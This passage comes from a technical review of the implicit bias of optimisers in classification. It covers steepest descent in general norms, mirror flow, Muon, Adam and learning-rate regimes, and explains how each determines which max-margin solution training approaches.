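According to Tarmoun and colleagues, later papers by Wu and coauthors show that large steps can make the logistic loss fall faster while preserving the max-margin direction. Tarmoun and colleagues also report that *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) gives tight estimates of how long the unstable phase lasts in two dimensions.

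| Setting | Smoothness | Step size | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous network, full gradient | Twice continuously differentiable | Small constant, or growing as the loss falls | Modified margin never decreases; limit directions are KKT directions |
| Nearly homogeneous network, full gradient | Definable, with further technical conditions | Any constant, from a low enough loss | Converges to one KKT direction |
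| Homogeneous network, full gradient or random batches | ReLU allowed | Any constant, if the normalised margin stays positive | Normalised margin converges; direction approaches the set of critical points |
| Linear classifier, logistic loss, support vectors span the data | Smooth | Any constant | Max-margin direction, with error of order 1/ln t |
| Linear classifier, exponential loss | Smooth | 4 or more, in the two-example problem | Loss diverges; direction does not converge to the max-margin one |
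| Linear classifier, logistic or cross-entropy loss, symmetric data | Smooth | Large, within limits | Max-margin direction in the limit; angle at finite times can depend on the step size |

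## Steepest descent, mirror flow and Muon: changing the norm that is maximised

The margins so far have mostly been Euclidean because gradient descent measures its steps with the Euclidean norm. An optimiser that measures steps with another norm maximises a margin defined by that norm, which can produce a different classifier.

### Steepest descent in a general norm

A small step v changes the loss R by approximately ∇R·v. Among all steps of norm 1, steepest descent takes one that makes this number as negative as possible. The decrease it achieves is the dual norm of the gradient, defined by

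‖g‖∗ = max g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Normalised steepest descent multiplies the unit step by a learning rate, and the ordinary version also multiplies it by ‖∇R‖∗. In the limit of small steps, both follow the same path at different speeds.

Suppose the negative gradient is (2, 1). The choice of norm determines the step:

- With the Euclidean norm, the step points along (2, 1). This is gradient descent.
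- With the ℓ₁ norm, the whole step goes into the coordinate with the largest gradient, so it is (1, 0). This is coordinate descent.
- With the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any coordinate, every coordinate can move by 1 at no extra cost. The step is (1, 1), the signs of the negative gradient. This is sign descent, which Adam approximates.
- If the weights form a matrix, one can use the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. When the negative gradient is UΣVᵀ, with the singular values in Σ, the step is UVᵀ. It keeps the singular directions and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. This is spectral descent.

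Now train a one-layer classifier on the single positive example (2, 1). The negative gradient always points along (2, 1), so each method repeats the same step direction forever. These directions are also the max-margin directions for the three vector norms:

| Norm | Method | Smallest w with 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 | Limiting direction | Largest normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
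| ℓ₁ | Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| ℓ∞ | Sign descent | (⅓, ⅓) | (1, 1) | 3 |

The margins in the last column are not comparable with one another, because each divides by a different norm.

### The theorem for linear classifiers

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, showed that this correspondence holds for any norm when the data are separable and the loss is exponential. The main step is a lower bound on the dual norm of the gradient. Let u be a classifier of norm 1 with the largest possible margin, γ. The negative gradient of the loss R is Σ e^(−qᵢ) yᵢxᵢ, where qᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ), so its inner product with u is at least γR. Hence ‖∇R‖∗ ≥ γR.

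Under normalised steepest flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇R‖∗, so ln(1/R) grows at a rate of at least γ. Meanwhile ‖w‖ grows at a rate of at most 1. Since the margin is at least ln(1/R), the normalised margin at a late time t is at least

(γt − ln R(0)) / (t + ‖w(0)‖),

which tends to γ. Nothing in this argument uses angles or any other property special to the Euclidean norm.

The theorem determines the margin but not always the direction. In the earlier problem with positive examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), the ℓ∞ max-margin solutions are the vectors (1, w₂) with w₂ between ½ and 1. Sign descent always steps along (1, 1), so it converges in direction to the solution with w₂ = 1.

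With the squared loss, gradient descent from zero keeps the weights in the span of the inputs, so it finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Steepest descent in another norm can leave that span. In an example with the ℓ_{4/3} norm, Gunasekar and colleagues found that the limit depended on the step size and, even for infinitesimal steps, was not the exact fit with the smallest ℓ_{4/3} norm.

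*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the linear theorem to several classes and the cross-entropy loss. The classifier is now a matrix with one row per class, so spectral norms can be used. The paper covers p-norms of the matrix entries and Schatten norms, which are p-norms of the singular values. With n examples and step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the margin gap shrinks at least as fast as (ln t + n)/√t.

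For cross-entropy, the proof replaces R in the gradient bound with the average probability that the classifier gives to wrong classes. This quantity nearly equals the loss when the loss is small. It also bounds the curvature term in each step for every norm in both families. The theorem for two classes does not carry over directly to the Schatten norms, because treating the matrix as one long vector would lose the singular values.

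### What replaces the radial and tangential split

The linear proof compares the weights with a fixed best direction u. This does not work for a deep network, because the gradients of its outputs change with the weights. For homogeneous networks, *Flavors of Margin* instead follows Lyu and Li in tracking a smoothed margin, γ̃ = ln(1/R)/‖θ‖^L, but with a general norm.

Lyu and Li's split of the velocity into radial and tangential parts requires the Euclidean norm. *Flavors of Margin* replaces it with two inequalities. Let s = ‖∇R‖∗. Under steepest flow the weights move at speed s, measured in the chosen norm, and the loss falls at the rate s². By the triangle inequality, ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most s. By Euler's theorem and the definition of the dual norm,

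L R ln(1/R) ≤ −θ·∇R ≤ ‖θ‖ s.

Therefore

d(ln γ̃)/dt ≥ s²/(R ln(1/R)) − Ls/‖θ‖ ≥ Ls/‖θ‖ − Ls/‖θ‖ = 0.

The margin measured in the optimiser's own norm grows, but margins measured in other norms may fall. The proof is shorter than the Euclidean one but, unlike it, does not give a simple formula for the margin's growth in terms of how fast the weights turn.

Every limit direction is again a KKT point of the max-margin problem, with ½‖θ‖² in the chosen norm as its objective. An earlier version of *Flavors of Margin* proved this only for norms whose square is smooth, which excluded coordinate and sign descent. The version published in 2026 covers every norm. Its proof shows directly that the limit is stationary, without using a sequence of approximate KKT points, so it does not establish how close the weights are to stationarity at any finite time.

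### How the norm interacts with depth

In a diagonal network of depth L, the cheapest way to produce βⱼ is still to make all L weights in its chain equal in size. If the optimiser measures weights with a p-norm, the p-th powers in the chain then add up to L|βⱼ|^(p/L). The max-margin problem therefore penalises β with the exponent p/L:

| Method | Penalty at depth 1 | Penalty at depth 2 | Penalty at depth 4 |
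|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ℓ₁ | ℓ_{1/2} | ℓ_{1/4} |
| Gradient descent | ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ | ℓ_{1/2} |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ |

Depth does not change the penalty under sign descent. On the example (2, 1), a two-layer diagonal network with equal positive starting weights tends to β = (1, 0) under gradient flow. Under sign descent, all four weights grow equally, so β tends to (1, 1), as it does with one layer. The table describes the true optimum of each problem, which training may not reach.

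### Which margin helps on a sparse task

*Flavors of Margin* compared the three methods by training wider ReLU networks on data labelled by a small, sparse one. The ℓ₁ norm favours sparse weights, so the theory suggests that coordinate descent should generalise best and sign descent worst.

After the networks had fitted the training data, each method increased its own margin and ended with a larger value of it than the other two. Smaller starting weights also led to larger final margins. More of the coordinate descent runs generalised well, as expected, but these were not always the runs with the largest ℓ₁ margin. (The paper labels margins by the dual norm, so it calls this one the ℓ∞ margin.)

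One experiment separated the effects of early and late training by running gradient descent until training accuracy was perfect and then switching to coordinate descent. Test accuracy was only slightly better than with gradient descent alone, and far below that of runs that used coordinate descent throughout. The switched runs even had smaller ℓ₁ margins than the runs that stayed with gradient descent. Most of coordinate descent's advantage therefore came from early training, which the margin theorem does not cover.

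### Mirror flow

Mirror flow changes the geometry in another way. It uses a strictly convex function Φ of the weights, called the potential, and follows

d∇Φ(θ)/dt = −∇R(θ).

With Φ = ½‖θ‖², this is gradient flow. Another example is the hyperbolic entropy,

Φ(θ) = Σ (θⱼ arcsinh(θⱼ/√λ) − √(θⱼ² + λ)), with λ > 0,

for which ∂Φ/∂θⱼ = arcsinh(θⱼ/√λ). Starting from zero, the flow gives θⱼ = √λ sinh(Gⱼ), where G is the accumulated negative gradient. This has the same form as the solution for a two-layer diagonal network whose weights all start at α. Apart from a rescaling of time, gradient flow on those weights is mirror flow on β with √λ = 2α².

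Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found what takes the place of the squared norm. Define

S(θ) = θ·∇Φ(θ) − Φ(θ).

Differentiating gives dS/dt = θ·d∇Φ/dt = −θ·∇R. By Euler's theorem, this equals Lν with ν = Σ e^(−qᵢ)qᵢ, which is also the rate at which ½‖θ‖² grows under gradient flow. If the potential is a sum of one term per layer, so is S. The output has degree 1 in each layer separately, so each layer's term in S grows at rate ν, and the difference between any two layers' terms is constant. This is the balance equation, which for gradient flow reduces to the known conservation law for the layers' squared norms.

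S need not be a power of a norm, but it approaches one when the weights are large:

| Potential | S(θ) | Norm at large scale |
|---|---|---|
| ½‖θ‖₂² | ½‖θ‖₂² | Euclidean |
| Hyperbolic entropy | Σ √(θⱼ² + λ) | ℓ₁ |
| ‖θ‖ₚᵖ/p + λ‖θ‖₂²/2, p > 2 | (1 − 1/p)‖θ‖ₚᵖ + λ‖θ‖₂²/2 | ℓₚ |

The function in the last column is, up to a constant factor, what Jacobs and Montúfar call the horizon function. The smoothed margin is ln(1/R)/(αS)^(L/α), where α now denotes the degree of S at large scale, which is 1 for the hyperbolic entropy and p for the potential in the last row. They prove that this margin never decreases once R is below 1, provided the potential satisfies a curvature condition, as all those in the table do.

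The limits are KKT points of the problem of minimising the squared horizon function subject to the margin constraints. The proof adapts Lyu and Li's for the ℓₚ potentials and uses the connection to gradient flow for the hyperbolic entropy. Jacobs and Montúfar state that the direction converges, but their general assumptions also allow the Mexican hat example, in which gradient flow circles forever. Without a further condition such as definability, the result can therefore hold only for limit directions.

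### Few or many active units

In a two-layer ReLU network, let cⱼ be the output weight of unit j times the ℓ_α norm of its incoming weights. The same calculation as for diagonal networks shows that the max-margin problem minimises Σ|cⱼ|^(α/2). A single unit with |cⱼ| = 1 gives a sum of 1. Splitting it into two halves that produce the same function gives 1.41 for the hyperbolic entropy, 1 for gradient flow and 0.71 for p = 3. Minimising the sum therefore favours few active units for the hyperbolic entropy and many for p = 3.

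Jacobs and Montúfar saw this difference when they trained networks with 100 hidden units on labels from a network with three. They also trained VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The hyperbolic entropy gave the best validation accuracy in their search over learning rates and λ, and pruning small weights did less damage after training with it than after gradient descent.

The value of λ does not affect the horizon function, but it can make the predicted limit take impractically long to approach. With n weights, the hyperbolic entropy's S is at least n√λ even when every weight is zero, so S resembles the ℓ₁ norm only after that norm has grown well past n√λ. Since S^L grows like ln t, this takes a time of order exp((n√λ)^L). For a two-layer network with 1,000 weights and λ = 0.0001, the exponent is 100, so the time is about 10⁴³, up to constants. Setting λ = 1/n² removes the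 problem. In the VGG-16 runs, λ also had to be small to change the distribution of the weights.

### Muon and momentum

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices that has attracted attention for training large language models. It keeps a running average of past gradients, called the momentum,

M(t) = βM(t−1) + (1−β)G(t),

where G(t) is the current gradient and β is now a number between 0 and 1. It then replaces M = UΣVᵀ with the orthogonalised matrix UVᵀ and steps against it. Without momentum, this is spectral descent. Applying the sign function to M instead gives Signum, the momentum version of sign descent.

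When Muon updates several matrices with the same learning rate, it is steepest descent in a single norm, the largest of the matrices' spectral norms. If the learning rates differ, each spectral norm is divided by its matrix's learning rate before the largest is taken. A matrix with ten times the learning rate of the others can therefore have ten times their spectral norm without increasing the overall norm.

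Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, credit Fan and colleagues with proving that Muon with exact orthogonalisation reaches the largest spectral margin for linear classifiers. Gronich and Vardi, in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a counterpart for networks trained with Muon, Signum or gradient descent with momentum. If the weights converge in direction, the limit is a KKT point of the max-margin problem in the norm that matches the optimiser.

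Momentum mixes in old gradients, which are larger than the current one because the loss is falling. With β = 0.9, the weight on an old gradient falls by 10% per step. If the gradients shrink faster than that, the oldest ones dominate the average, and the method may follow a direction that is long out of date.

A decaying learning rate η(t) prevents this. The gradient shrinks roughly like e^(−q), where q is the margin, so its relative rate of change is about dq/dt. This rate is at most of order η‖θ‖^(L−1). If η = t^(−a) with a < 1, the norm is at most of order t^(1−a), and this bound tends to zero exactly when a > 1 − 1/L. The momentum then aligns with the gradient, and the method approximates steepest descent closely enough for the KKT argument.

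The theorem assumes:

- The network is homogeneous of degree L ≥ 1 and continuously differentiable in its weights, which excludes ReLU.
- The loss is exponentially tailed, and there are two classes.
- The learning rate has an infinite total but falls faster than t^(1/L − 1). A two-layer linear network needs a rate that falls faster than 1/√t, and a four-layer one needs a rate that falls faster than t^(−3/4).
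- The norm of the weights eventually stays above some positive number.
- The weights converge in direction, and the limit has a positive margin.

It also treats training as a continuous flow with full gradients and exact orthogonalisation. Directional convergence has been proved for gradient flow, but not for Muon or Signum.

Gronich and Vardi tested the result on two-layer networks that classified 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd, with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8). With both ReLU and squared ReLU units, Muon reached the largest margin in its spectral norm, Signum and Adam in the ℓ∞ norm, and normalised gradient descent in the Euclidean norm. The cosine between the current and final weights stayed above 0.99 throughout the second half of training, which they cite as evidence of directional convergence. But with this learning rate, the second half contains only about 13% of the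 total step length, so the weights had little opportunity to change direction.

### When practical Muon loses its spectral bias

Computing UVᵀ exactly is expensive for large matrices. The standard version of Muon divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, and then applies the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to the singular values five times. These are called Newton–Schulz iterations. They push singular values of moderate size to somewhere near 1.

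Wu and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, this version converges to the Frobenius max-margin direction, as gradient descent does. The constant ε causes the change, because the gradient G becomes much smaller than ε as the loss falls, and dividing by ‖G‖ + ε then leaves a tiny matrix. Near zero the polynomial is approximately 3.4445s, so applying it five times multiplies the singular values by about 485. The update is therefore approximately 485G/ε, which is a gradient descent step with a very large step size.

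The error in this approximation is of order ‖G‖². Since the gradient shrinks like 1/t, the errors sum to a finite value, and the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path. That path goes to infinity along the Frobenius max-margin direction, so Muon's weights do too. The result also holds with momentum for the logistic loss, under a stricter limit on the step size.

With ε = 0 the Frobenius bias can disappear, but the spectral one need not return. For a single example given by the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the limits are also diagonal, and the ratio of the first entry to the second identifies the bias:

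| Update | Limiting ratio |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 |
| Exact orthogonalisation | 1 |
| Standard polynomial, five iterations, ε = 0 | 0.62 |
| Cubic polynomial (3s − s³)/2, one iteration, ε = 0 | 1.57 |
| Cubic polynomial, five iterations, ε = 0 | 1.00002 |
| Either polynomial, five iterations, fixed ε > 0 | 2 |

The standard polynomial makes the smaller singular value the larger one because it keeps moving values around 1 instead of converging to it. More iterations do not fix this. The cubic polynomial converges to exact orthogonalisation. Wu and colleagues used it to recover the spectral margin, even with fixed ε, by letting the number of iterations grow like ln t. Their rule requires 63 iterations per step after 300,000 steps.

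The Frobenius result applies to training that continues until the loss is extremely small. With the default settings, the update becomes nearly linear only when the gradient's norm is well below ε/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof also needs very small steps, at most 4ε/485, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, for the logistic loss without momentum and inputs of Frobenius norm 1. Simulations reached the Frobenius direction with a step of 0.05, but on a single example, where large steps cannot cause oscillations. Wu and colleagues leave the cases of random batches and nonlinear networks open.

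### Random batches

The noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent fades as the gradients shrink. Normalised methods discard the size of each batch's gradient, so a batch that the classifier already gets right changes the weights as much as one it gets wrong. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) shows that this can prevent even correct classification.

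Their example has two inputs, (1, −ε) in class 1 and (ε, −1) in class 2, with ε now any number between 0 and 1. Let v be the difference between the weight vectors of the two classes. Sign descent with batches of one example moves v along (1, −1) for the first input and along (−1, 1) for the second. If v starts at zero, it therefore remains a multiple c(1, −1). Classifying the first input correctly requires c > 0 and classifying the second correctly requires c < 0, so no sequence of step sizes classifies both correctly. With the full gradient, the first step moves v along (1, 1), which classifies both correctly.

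Momentum helps by averaging over batches. Let m be the number of batches per pass through the data and let B bound the ℓ₁ norm of the inputs. Li and colleagues proved that, with decaying steps, the normalised margin reaches at least

γ − 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)B

in the limit, provided this number is positive. Larger batches or a β closer to 1 bring it closer to the full-batch value γ. The requirement is severe. With ten batches and γ = 0.1B, β must exceed 0.99995. In their experiment with ten batches, β = 0.99 was enough for normalised gradient descent to approach the max-margin solution, although the bound is negative there for any dataset.

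A different remedy, variance reduction, computes the full gradient once per pass and uses it to correct each batch's gradient. Li and colleagues proved that this restores the full-batch margin exactly for any batch size, with or without momentum, but their bound on the convergence rate worsens quickly as the number of batches grows.

Without either remedy, training can succeed but still end at a different classifier. Li and colleagues analysed data in which each input lies along an axis belonging to its class. With batches of one, the limits of sign descent and normalised gradient descent depend only on how many examples each class has, not on how close they are to the boundary. Suppose two classes have 90 and 10 examples, and all inputs have the same length. Full-batch normalised gradient descent gives both classes equal weight. With batches of one, the first class gets nine times the weight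 of the second, and the normalised margin is 16% of the best possible. Spectral descent has the same limit, because the gradient of a linear classifier on one example has rank one, and orthogonalising a rank-one matrix only rescales it.

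## Adam and the learning-rate schedule

Adam often takes steps that resemble those of sign descent, which suggests a bias towards a large ℓ∞ margin. Some theorems confirm this bias, but others show that Adam favours the Euclidean margin, or that in some deep networks it favours no fixed margin. These results are consistent because they make different assumptions about a tiny constant in the update and about how the learning rate changes during training.

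### The update and its two limits

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g, and a running average v of its square:

m(t) = β₁m(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g(t) and v(t) = β₂v(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g(t)².

Both start at zero, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t to correct for the low start. With m̂ and v̂ for the corrected averages, the update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) m̂(t)/(√v̂(t) + ε).

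The stability constant ε prevents division by zero. The usual defaults are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10^(−8).

If the gradient changes slowly, m̂ is close to g and √v̂ is close to |g|, so the step in each coordinate is about −ηg/(|g| + ε). When the negative gradient is (0.002, 0.001), ε is negligible and the step is close to η(1, 1), as in sign descent. When the negative gradient is (2, 1) × 10^(−10), ε dominates and the step is about η(0.0196, 0.0099), almost parallel to the gradient.

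### Keeping the stability constant

As the loss tends to zero, every gradient eventually falls far below ε. *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020) analyses Adam without momentum (β₁ = 0) and RMSProp, a similar method without the bias correction, for homogeneous networks, including ReLU networks. In both methods, the denominator tends to the same constant for every weight, so late training follows gradient flow at a different speed. Every limit direction is therefore a KKT point of the Euclidean max-margin problem.

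AdaGrad, an older method, behaves differently because it keeps early gradients at full weight. It divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients, plus a constant. The sum stays finite because the gradients shrink quickly. If sⱼ is the limit of the denominator for weight j, late training is gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to 1/sⱼ for each weight. Wang and colleagues proved that the limit directions of the weights are KKT points for minimising ½Σsⱼθⱼ² subject to the margin constraints.

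The values sⱼ depend on where training starts. Suppose AdaGrad's flow trains a linear classifier on the single positive example (2, 1), with the exponential loss and a constant of 0.01 inside the square root. The ratio w₂/w₁ tends to 0.94 when training starts at w = (0, 0), but to 0.51 when it starts at w = (2, 1). The first ratio is close to the ℓ∞ answer of 1, and the second to the Euclidean answer of 0.5.

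Wang and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and found that AdaGrad ended with a smaller Euclidean margin and lower test accuracy than RMSProp or Adam without momentum.

### Setting the constant to zero

Training rarely continues until √v̂ is as small as ε, so a theorem about later behaviour may have little relevance to ordinary runs. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) therefore set ε to zero in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*. They proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, the normalised ℓ∞ margin converges to its maximum. The theorem covers the exponential and logistic losses. It requires β₁ ≤ β₂, a learning rate that decreases to zero but has an infinite sum, and a nonzero initial gradient for every weight. It also requires a mild technical condition on the learning rate, which all the schedules below satisfy.

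The proof must account for steps larger than η, because with Adam's default settings a single step can change a weight by up to about 7.3η. Zhang and colleagues showed that, averaged over a long run, the steps are no larger than those of sign descent. This bounds the growth of the ℓ∞ norm, as the steepest descent argument requires.

If the learning rate η is proportional to t^(−a), the bound on the margin gap shrinks like t^(−a/2) for a < 2/3 and like t^(−(1−a)) for a between 2/3 and 1. The bound shrinks fastest near a = 2/3, roughly like t^(−1/3). At a = 1 it is only of order 1/ln t, the same as for gradient descent with a fixed step.

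### Both margins in one run

With a small positive ε, one run can approach the ℓ∞ solution first and the Euclidean solution much later. Take the example (2, 1) again, with the exponential loss, ε = 10^(−8) and w = (0, 0) at the start. Setting β₁ = β₂ = 0 removes the averaging, and in the limit of small steps one can then solve for the path exactly. Progress depends only on the sum of the learning rates so far:

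| w₂/w₁ | Training loss | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10^(−8) | 6.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 × 10^(−15) | 1.3 million |
| 0.60 | 10^(−35) | 2 × 10^26 |
| 0.50 (limit) | 0 | ∞ |

At a constant learning rate of 0.001, the loss reaches ε after about 6,400 steps. At that point, the classifier is still very close to the ℓ∞ solution. Moving halfway to the Euclidean solution takes about 1.3 billion steps.

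*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* proves that this separation holds generally for linear classifiers trained with full gradients and sufficiently small ε. While the steps are sign-like, the margin grows by about γ per unit of accumulated learning rate, where γ is the best ℓ∞ margin. The gradients therefore reach ε when the accumulated rate is about ln(1/ε)/γ, and the weights then have a norm of order ln(1/ε). To turn towards the Euclidean solution, the weights must move a distance comparable to this norm. The steps are now gradient-like, so this distance grows only logarithmically with the accumulated rate, and the accumulated rate must reach a power of 1/ε.

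The number of steps this takes depends on the schedule. If η is proportional to t^(−a) with 1/3 < a < 1, the updates become gradient-like after on the order of (ln(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)) steps, but getting measurably closer to the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. If a = 1, the number of steps before the updates become gradient-like grows like a power of 1/ε, and the number needed to get measurably closer to the Euclidean solution is exponential in a power of 1/ε. These estimates assume that no classifier maximises both margins.

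The paper also tests this on eight synthetic datasets with 64 examples in 128 dimensions, using a learning rate proportional to 1/√t. With ε = 10^(−11), 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin between the two solutions remained when the update differed from a pure gradient step by only about 6%. As in grokking, the remaining change in the classifier can raise or lower test accuracy long after it has fitted the training data.

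### Homogeneous networks with a fast-decaying rate

For deeper networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves an ℓ∞ result for Adam with ε = 0. The assumptions are mostly those of its theorem for Muon, including convergence in direction and a learning rate that falls faster than t^(1/L − 1). For Adam, the rate must also never increase, β₁ must not exceed β₂, and every weight must have a gradient bounded away from zero for a short initial period.

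With such a learning rate, Adam's moving averages m̂ and v̂ closely track the gradient and its square, just as Muon's momentum tracks the gradient. The ratio m̂/√v̂ therefore tends to the sign of the gradient for every weight whose gradient is not negligible. The limit direction is a KKT point of the ℓ∞ max-margin problem.

The theorem extends to ReLU networks if the rescaled gradients of the outputs also converge, but this condition appeared to fail in the paper's experiments with two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST.

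Muon often trains a network's weight matrices while Adam trains the remaining parameters. The theory also covers this combination, and the limit is a KKT point for a hybrid norm. This norm is the larger of the ℓ∞ norm of Adam's parameters and r times the largest spectral norm among Muon's matrices, where r is the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's.

### Three regimes for the learning rate

Constant and slowly decaying learning rates are more common than the fast decay this theorem requires. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, analysed learning rates proportional to t^α, again with full gradients, ε = 0 and β₁ ≤ β₂, and in continuous time. They found three regimes:

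- **Slow (α < 1/L − 1).** The limit is a KKT point for the ℓ∞ margin, under the conditions already described.
- **Intermediate (1/L − 1 ≤ α ≤ 1/L − ½).** The limit is still a KKT point for the ℓ∞ margin if the gradient converges to a direction in which no coordinate is zero. Whether this holds without the condition is an open question.
- **Fast (α > 1/L − ½).** The limit is a KKT point for a weighted Euclidean margin, with weights that depend on the history of the run. For deep linear networks, no single norm gives a margin that works for every run.

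The names describe how far the learning rate would allow the weights to move. The thresholds fall as the degree L rises:

| Degree L | 1/L − 1 | 1/L − ½ | Regime of a constant rate (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ½ | Intermediate, at the lower boundary |
| 2 | −½ | 0 | Intermediate, at the upper boundary |
| 3 | −⅔ | −⅙ | Fast |

A constant rate is in the fast regime for every L > 2. A rate proportional to 1/√t is never in the fast regime, because 1/L − ½ is always greater than −½. For linear classifiers, every rate that decays like a power of t is in the slow regime, which agrees with the result of Zhang and colleagues.

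### Why the second-moment estimate freezes

In the slow regime, both averages can follow the gradient because it shrinks by a smaller and smaller fraction per step.

Above the first threshold, steps of size η would make the gradient shrink faster than any fixed exponential. But v(t) includes the term β₂v(t−1), so it is at least β₂v(t−1). If the gradient shrinks faster than √v, Adam's steps become small and the loss falls more slowly. This feedback keeps the gradient shrinking at a rate where each step multiplies it by about √β₂.

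Under this balance, ln(1/R) grows in proportion to t and scales with the norm to the power L, so the norm grows like t^(1/L). The step size must then be of order t^(1/L − 1). Since η is proportional to t^α, the ratio |m̂|/√v̂ must shrink like t^(−ζ), where ζ = α − (1/L − 1).

Dividing v(t) by β₂^t removes its built-in decay. The result can only increase, and each step increases it by a fraction of order g²/v, or about t^(−2ζ). These fractions have a finite sum exactly when ζ > ½, which is the fast regime. The rescaled average for weight j then converges to a limit ωⱼ, so later gradients barely change it.

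Gronich and Vardi make this argument rigorous, assuming that the loss tends to zero and the normalised margin stays above some positive number. In the fast regime, late Adam is gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate for each weight in fixed proportion to 1/√ωⱼ. Every limit direction is a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½Σ√ωⱼ θⱼ² subject to the margin constraints.

This holds for any homogeneous network that satisfies the usual regularity conditions, including ReLU networks. The objective has the same form as AdaGrad's, because in both methods the relative learning rates stop changing but still depend on early gradients.

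In the intermediate regime, the rescaled averages grow without limit for every weight whose gradient is not negligible, so the early gradients lose their influence. If the gradient converges in direction and no coordinate vanishes, m̂/√v̂ shrinks by the same factor for every weight, and the steps follow the signs of the gradient, as in sign descent. This condition is demanding because it forces all the weights to the same magnitude in the limit and fails for a ReLU network with a permanently inactive unit.

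### Which regularisers the theory rules out

Gronich and Vardi define an implicit margin regulariser of an optimiser as a locally Lipschitz function R(θ) of the weights that obeys the chain rule and satisfies the following condition for every run on every dataset. If the loss tends to zero, the normalised margin stays above a positive number, and the weights converge in direction, then the limit direction, rescaled to margin 1, must be a KKT point of the problem of minimising R subject to the margin constraints. For gradient descent, ½‖θ‖² is such a regulariser.

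They proved two non-existence theorems for Adam in the fast regime with the exponential loss:

- For a linear network with two inputs and one unit per layer, every implicit margin regulariser is constant.
- For a deep linear network with any widths, at least two inputs and a single output, every convex implicit margin regulariser is constant.

If R is constant, every direction with a positive margin satisfies the KKT conditions, so R doesn't distinguish between them. Squared norms are convex and not constant, so the theorems rule out all of them, including the squared ℓ∞ and Euclidean norms. The theorems don't rule out a non-convex regulariser for wider linear networks, and they don't cover ReLU networks.

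The proof for one unit per layer uses two positive examples, (B, 1) and (M, 0), with M much larger than B. The network computes b₁⋯b_{L−1}(u·x), where u holds the two weights of the first layer. Late in training, the second example has a much larger output than the first and no longer affects the gradient. But early in training, it can produce large gradients for u₁ and leave ω₁ large.

The limit of u points along (B/√ω₁, 1/√ω₂). With B = 2, this direction is (1, 1) if ω₁ is 4 times ω₂, (½, 1) if it is 16 times, and (0.2, 1) if it is 100 times. By choosing the starting weights and a large enough M, Gronich and Vardi can make the network converge to any direction with 0 < u₁ < u₂ and positive b's.

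After rescaling to margin 1, all these limits lie on the surface where the output on (B, 1) equals 1. Only that example is a support vector, so by the KKT conditions the gradient of R is perpendicular to the surface at each limit, and R is constant on the surface. Varying B and the scale of the data gives other surfaces that share boundary points with this one, so R is constant on the whole region. By symmetry, the same holds for the remaining signs and orderings of the weights.

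Gronich and Vardi checked this numerically for L = 2 and a learning rate that grows like t^0.15. They ran Adam from 142 starting points on a single dataset, for 600,000 steps each. The final directions covered a broad region of the sphere, and none moved by more than 0.012 during the last 100,000 steps.

### How fast the loss falls

The balance between the gradient and √v also predicts the speed of training. In the fast regime, and in the intermediate regime above its lower boundary, the training loss satisfies

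ln(1/loss) ≈ ½ ln(1/β₂) × t.

The leading term depends on β₂ but not on the depth, the data or the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.999, the logarithm of the loss falls by about 0.0005 per step. Reducing the loss from 1 to 10^(−20) lowers its logarithm by 46.05, which takes about 92,000 steps. With β₂ = 0.99, it takes about 9,200. Under gradient descent with a fixed step, a linear classifier would need on the order of 10^20 steps.

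The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how long ε stays negligible. At a decay rate of 0.0005 per step, √v̂ falls from 1 to the default ε of 10^(−8) in about 37,000 steps. In a large network, the gradient for a single weight usually starts well below 1, so ε can dominate the denominator sooner.

In the slow regime, the loss falls more slowly, at a rate that depends on the learning-rate schedule. Specifically, ln(1/loss) grows like t^(L(α+1)), which is t^0.9 for a three-layer network with α = −0.7.

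### Tests on MNIST

Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. For L = 3 the thresholds are about −0.67 and −0.17, so their five schedules cover all three regimes. In the first experiment they set ε to zero, multiplied the usual starting weights by 10^(−4), and trained until the loss reached 10^(−20). They ran each schedule from five random starts.

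| α | Regime | Late fall in the loss | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −0.1 | Fast | Close to prediction | Small and decreasing |
| −0.3 and −0.5 | Intermediate | Close to prediction | In between |
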